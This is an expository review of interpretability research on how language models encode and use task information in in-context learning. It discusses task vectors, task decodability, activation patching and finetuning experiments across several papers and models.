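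So the model first identifies the country, then converts it into the kind of answer shown in the examples, rather than handling "capital of the country that contains this city" as a single unit. The country is a fact about the query rather than the latent task, so these results mainly show steps within what Han and colleagues call decoding.

Accuracy, the separation of countries in these heads and the effect of patching all increase with the number of examples, but not at the same rate. With very few examples, the heads already separate the countries to some extent, but patching them has little effect. With two examples, the expected capital still ranked around 1,000th or worse in about 30% of cases. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't yet use this circuit for the task, however well it separates the countries. In this case, a fairly clear representation does little for performance.

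Gemma-2 2B has a weaker and noisier version of the same circuit, and lower accuracy with 20 examples:

| Query | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
| City | 72% | 48% |
| University | 26% | 58% |
| Landmark | 67% | 23% |

Missing knowledge can't easily explain all of these failures. The model gives the right calling code for 58% of universities, so it can presumably identify the countries they are in, and its results for cities and landmarks show that it can recall many capitals. But it names the right capital for only 26% of universities. Either it often fails to infer from the examples that the task is to find a university's country and then that country's capital, or it often fails to carry out those two steps together.

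### Tasks set by a number

Some latent tasks differ only in a number, such as "add 4" and "add 7". Hong and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on such tasks and computed a task vector for each number added. With 4, 8 or 16 numbers, the vectors lay almost exactly on a straight line, in numerical order. Points between the ends of the line also worked as task vectors. For example, a point one third of the way from the vector for "add 1" to the vector for "add 10" should make the model add 4. With 32 consecutive numbers, accuracy fell to about 90% and the vectors formed a small helix, with odd and even numbers on separate arcs.

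In a similar experiment, the transformer predicted points on a circle, and the circle's radius defined the task. The task vectors for different radii formed a smooth curve, and moving a task vector along this curve changed the radius of the predicted circle.

TD is a poor measure for such tasks. Hong and colleagues plotted the vectors for 24 radii between 1 and 4, spaced only 0.13 apart. The hidden states for neighbouring radii could easily overlap, and a nearest-neighbour vote would then often choose the wrong radius. TD would be low even if the model's predicted circles were off by only a few hundredths.

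## Does the encoding cause the performance?

The correlation between task decodability (TD) and accuracy doesn't show that a clearer encoding makes a model more accurate. Testing that requires changing the encoding and seeing whether accuracy changes too. Han and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.1 8B by patching hidden states, finetuning some of the layers, and naming the task in the prompt.

### Patching in the right task

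For each task, Han and colleagues averaged the hidden states from 100 prompts and patched the average into the model while it worked on other prompts for the same task. They patched at the layer where task decodability (TD) peaks, which is layer 15 for parts of speech and layer 13 for bitwise operators. In a separate run, they patched in the average for the null class.

| Task family | Average for the right task | Average for the null class |
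|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | +14% | −15% |
| Bitwise operators | +2% | −6% |

If these are percentage points, accuracy on parts of speech rose from about 26% to about 40% with the right average and fell to about 11% with the null average.

The two versions of the paper describe the numbers differently. The first presents them as averages over the six tasks in each family, while the ICML version uses the same four numbers to contrast tasks that the model separates well with tasks that overlap with the null class. These groupings differ, because AND and OR are well separated but belong to the bitwise family, and Adjective and Preposition are part-of-speech tasks but overlap with the null class. The first version refers to a separate panel of its figure for parts of speech, which supports reading the numbers as family averages. So they compare part-of-speech tasks with bitwise arithmetic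 tasks, and don't show that patching works better on well-separated tasks, though Han and colleagues do report that pattern in words.

The difference between the two patches' effects is still good evidence that something distinguishing noun prompts from null prompts at layer 15 affects the answers. Both patches are averages over many prompts, inserted at the same layer, so general disruption probably can't explain why one helps and the other hurts. The patch also doesn't necessarily erase the query, as it might have in the small transformer, because later layers can still attend to the query's own tokens.

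The average over pronoun prompts may raise accuracy without encoding the task, though. The average could also carry information about which answers are common, and making "it" a more likely answer would raise accuracy even if the model had not identified the task as finding pronouns. A better test would be to patch the noun average into verb prompts and count how often the model gives the first noun. Hendel and colleagues ran a similar test with the first and last items of a list.

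The small effect on bitwise tasks is hard to interpret. If XOR prompts and null prompts have nearly the same average hidden state, the "right" and "wrong" patches are nearly identical. And if the model hasn't inferred XOR from the examples, averaging its hidden states over 100 prompts may not produce a good encoding of XOR. So we can't tell from this experiment how much a good encoding would help.

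### Finetuning, and naming the task

Han and colleagues next finetuned either the first ten or the last ten of the model's 32 layers. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, with 10,000 samples and a separate model for each task family. They computed the loss only on the answers. In another experiment they left the weights unchanged and stated the task in the prompt, for instance "Find the first noun in the sentence" or the name of the operator.

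| Llama-3.1 8B, 4-shot | Parts of speech: TD | Parts of speech: accuracy | Bitwise: TD | Bitwise: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.68 | about 26% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | much higher | about 90% |
| Last 10 layers tuned | 0.68 | about 32% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | much higher | higher |

(The accuracies of about 32% and about 90% follow from the reported advantage of early-layer tuning, 37 points for parts of speech and 24 for bitwise operators.)

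At first sight, the tuning results are what the encoding account predicts. Tuning the early layers improves TD and accuracy a lot, while tuning the late layers leaves TD unchanged and improves accuracy less. The XNOR result fits too. After early-layer tuning, the model was nearly perfect on every operator except XNOR, which Han and colleagues describe as overlapping with the null class. Average accuracy was about 90%, so accuracy on XNOR must have been only 40–50%.

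But TD had to stay the same after late-layer tuning, whatever the model learned, so the lack of change isn't a finding. Information in a transformer passes from lower layers to higher ones, so on the same prompt, changes to layers 23–32 can't affect the hidden states at layer 13 or 15, where TD was measured.

What the model did learn is a problem for the account. With the encoding at layer 13 fixed, accuracy on the bitwise tasks rose from 26.2% to 66.3%. Suppose that the later layers knew the operator only as well as the nearest-neighbour vote does, and carried out whichever operator they had without error. They would use the right operator 43% of the time. A wrong operator agrees with the right one on at most three of the four combinations of two digits, so for random inputs it gives the right 5-digit answer at most $0.75^5$, or 24%, of the time. Accuracy would then be at most about

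$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.24 \approx 0.57$$

The tuned model did better than that, so its late layers were probably using information about the operator that TD doesn't capture. That information could be in the layer-13 hidden state, in directions that have little effect on which states are nearest to each other. Or the late layers could have gotten it from the examples through attention.

On the part-of-speech tasks, naming the task and tuning the early layers give almost the same TD (0.97 and 0.95), but accuracy is 34.4% with naming and 69.4% with tuning. Tuning must have done more than make the tasks easier to tell apart. The first ten layers process the query sentence as well as the examples, so training them to find first nouns may have taught them to mark nouns or to keep track of which came first. That would give decoding better input, and TD could rise at the same time without causing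 the gain in accuracy.

Han and colleagues advise caution about the prompting results, because the prompts for different tasks now contain different words. The hidden states could cluster by those words alone. The bitwise results suggest that they do, because TD is already high in the earliest layers.

The accuracy figure is informative even if the TD figure isn't. An instruction to find the first noun leaves little doubt about what the task is, yet the model still failed on about two thirds of the queries. Most of its failures on these tasks are therefore probably due to difficulty carrying out the task rather than identifying it. Patching also seems to have helped more than telling the model what to do (about 40% against 34.4%, if the patching effects are in percentage points). This is odd, and it is another reason to suspect that the patched-in averages contain more than the identity of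 the task.

Han and colleagues allow that either encoding or decoding can be the bottleneck. A decoding bottleneck explains how task decodability (TD) can be high while accuracy is low, as in the prompting experiment. But neither bottleneck explains why the late-tuned model was more accurate on bitwise tasks than its measured encoding should allow.

### A theorem about separability

A theorem seems to rule that last result out. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, proved that accuracy can't exceed the separability of the hidden states. They consider classification, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative". The model has an output vector $E_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and it answers with the token for which $E_v \cdot h$ is largest, where $h$ is the final hidden state. To answer "positive" rather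 than "negative", it needs

$$(E_{\text{positive}} - E_{\text{negative}}) \cdot h > 0$$

So the model separates the reviews with a flat boundary, and the difference between the two output vectors sets the boundary's direction. $S^*$ is the highest share of reviews that a flat boundary in any direction can classify correctly. The model uses one of these directions, so its accuracy is at most $S^*$. It reaches $S^*$ if its direction is the best one and no third token ever scores higher than both labels.

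Yang and colleagues call this second ingredient alignment, and find that examples in the prompt help mainly by improving it. Across six classification datasets, eight examples raised the accuracy of Llama2-70B by about 80 points, but a simple classifier trained on the hidden states could separate the labels nearly as well when the prompt had no examples. The model's own accuracy without examples was close to zero, far below chance, so it must mostly have answered with words that weren't among the labels. The labels become separable in early layers, and the hidden states turn towards the output vectors of the label words in later layers.

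They also removed the top tenth of previous-token attention heads, which attend to the preceding token, and the top tenth of induction heads, which here bring in the labels of earlier examples.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Main effect on the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | |
| Random heads | 79.13% | Negligible |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% | Less separable |
| Induction heads | 2.50% | Less aligned, about as separable |

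However, the theorem concerns the separability of *answers* within one task, while TD measures separation between *tasks*. Every film review in a dataset belongs to the same task, so there would be no other task to separate the reviews from. The theorem doesn't limit accuracy in terms of TD, so a TD of 0.43 with an accuracy of 66.3% doesn't contradict it.

Han and colleagues point out that TD and accuracy both increase with the number of examples, but work by Yang and colleagues weakens this as an argument for a causal link. When Yang and colleagues went from 4 to 24 examples, separability barely changed and alignment kept improving. So extra examples can raise accuracy by showing the model which words to answer with, and TD could rise at the same time for unrelated reasons.

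### Inferring the task without using it well

A more direct test of whether encoding matters is to build a network that must encode the task. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues did this in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024), using small transformers trained from scratch. In their "explicit" design, one network compresses all the examples into a short vector, and a second network answers the query from that vector alone. The query can't attend to the examples, which rules out shortcuts such as copying the answer of the most similar one. They compared this design with a standard transformer of the same size on problems including regression, classification, visual pattern puzzles and predicting the effects of switching off genes.

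The explicit design was no better. On queries like those in training, both designs did well, and the standard one was usually slightly ahead. On regression queries drawn from a distribution three times as wide, both did much worse, and the explicit design's performance declined slightly more. Yet the compressed vector contained the right task variables, such as the weights of a linear function. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the true formula for turning those variables into answers, performance on the unfamiliar queries improved significantly.

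Han and colleagues read the tie between the two designs as support for their view that standard transformers already infer the task variables, so forcing them to do it adds nothing. That could well be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why supplying the true formula helped. The explicit networks had a good encoding but used it badly on unfamiliar queries, so decoding limited their performance and a better encoding would have helped little.

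### Where in the prompt task information is usable

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that task information is often present but inert, based on two tests on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The Google DeepMind researchers used 14 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals, picking the last of five words and counting the fruits among three words. Each example had a question line starting with "Q:" and an answer line starting with "A:".

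One test checked whether a linear classifier could identify the prompt's task, out of 14, from a single hidden state. The classifier was almost always right after the first full example, whether the hidden state came from the "Q", the "A", the line break or either colon. Differences in vocabulary can't fully explain this, because accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary.

The other test was to insert the hidden state at the same position in a prompt without examples and check whether it worked as a task vector. The hidden state from the colon just before the answer worked for most tasks. With hidden states from the other tokens, accuracy was close to zero on most tasks.

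Even when trained only on tokens that don't transfer the task, the classifiers identified every simple task correctly from the colon before the answer. So the colon holds the same sort of label as those tokens, plus whatever makes the model do the task. A measure like TD could be detecting only the label.

This doesn't directly refute Han and colleagues, who measure TD at the token just before the answer, where transfer usually works. Transfer could also fail even if the model uses the information, because the model may combine hidden states from several tokens or layers, in which case patching only one would have little effect. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this limitation.

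Two of the 14 tasks suggest that some tasks do not fit into one vector. All three models improved substantially with more examples at counting colours and counting fruits, but the vector from a 32-shot prompt recovered less than half of the 32-shot accuracy. In Qwen3 models, the tasks that fell below half included simple ones, such as translating from English to French and picking the first of five words. Whether a task fits into one vector therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

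When a prompt has several subtasks, a vector may encode only the next one. If the task is to give the antonym of one word and then the maker of a product, the vector from the colon makes the model produce the antonym but not the maker. The information for the second subtask forms later, at the comma between the two answers. Patching in the hidden state from that comma gave 20–46% accuracy on the next answer, depending on the model, while patching the colon's hidden state into the same place gave less than 1%.

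### What one vector can carry

The conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, that a task vector acts like a single example, would explain why one vector sometimes falls short. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, the consequences are easy to work out. Let $\bar x$ be the input of that single example, a blend of the inputs in the prompt, and $\bar y$ its output, blended in the same way. From this one example, the model estimates the rule as the matrix

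$$W = \bar y\,\bar x^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wx = (\bar x \cdot x)\,\bar y$$

Whatever the input $x$ is, the output points along $\bar y$. Only its length and sign can vary.

This means the rule can't swap most pairs. Suppose it has to turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. Both are outputs, so both lie along $\bar y$, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the rule can only swap $x$ with itself or with $-x$.

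Llama-7B behaves much as this predicts, although its attention isn't linear. These are its accuracies with ten examples and with a task vector:

| Task | Ten examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Uppercase to lowercase | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Swap the case, either way | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Copy the letter | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonym | 0.83 | 0.73 |

With the vector for swapping case, the model can produce the right letter but can't determine its case, so its accuracy is close to 50%. Copying and antonyms are the two exceptions the algebra allows, if an antonym's vector is roughly the negative of the original word's.

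The case-swapping result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a task vector only selects the procedure that later layers run. Llama-7B can swap case, since it makes no mistakes when the examples are in the prompt. If the vector selected that ability, patching it in should have been enough. The model must therefore use something besides this one vector during ordinary in-context learning, and the most obvious candidate is the examples themselves.
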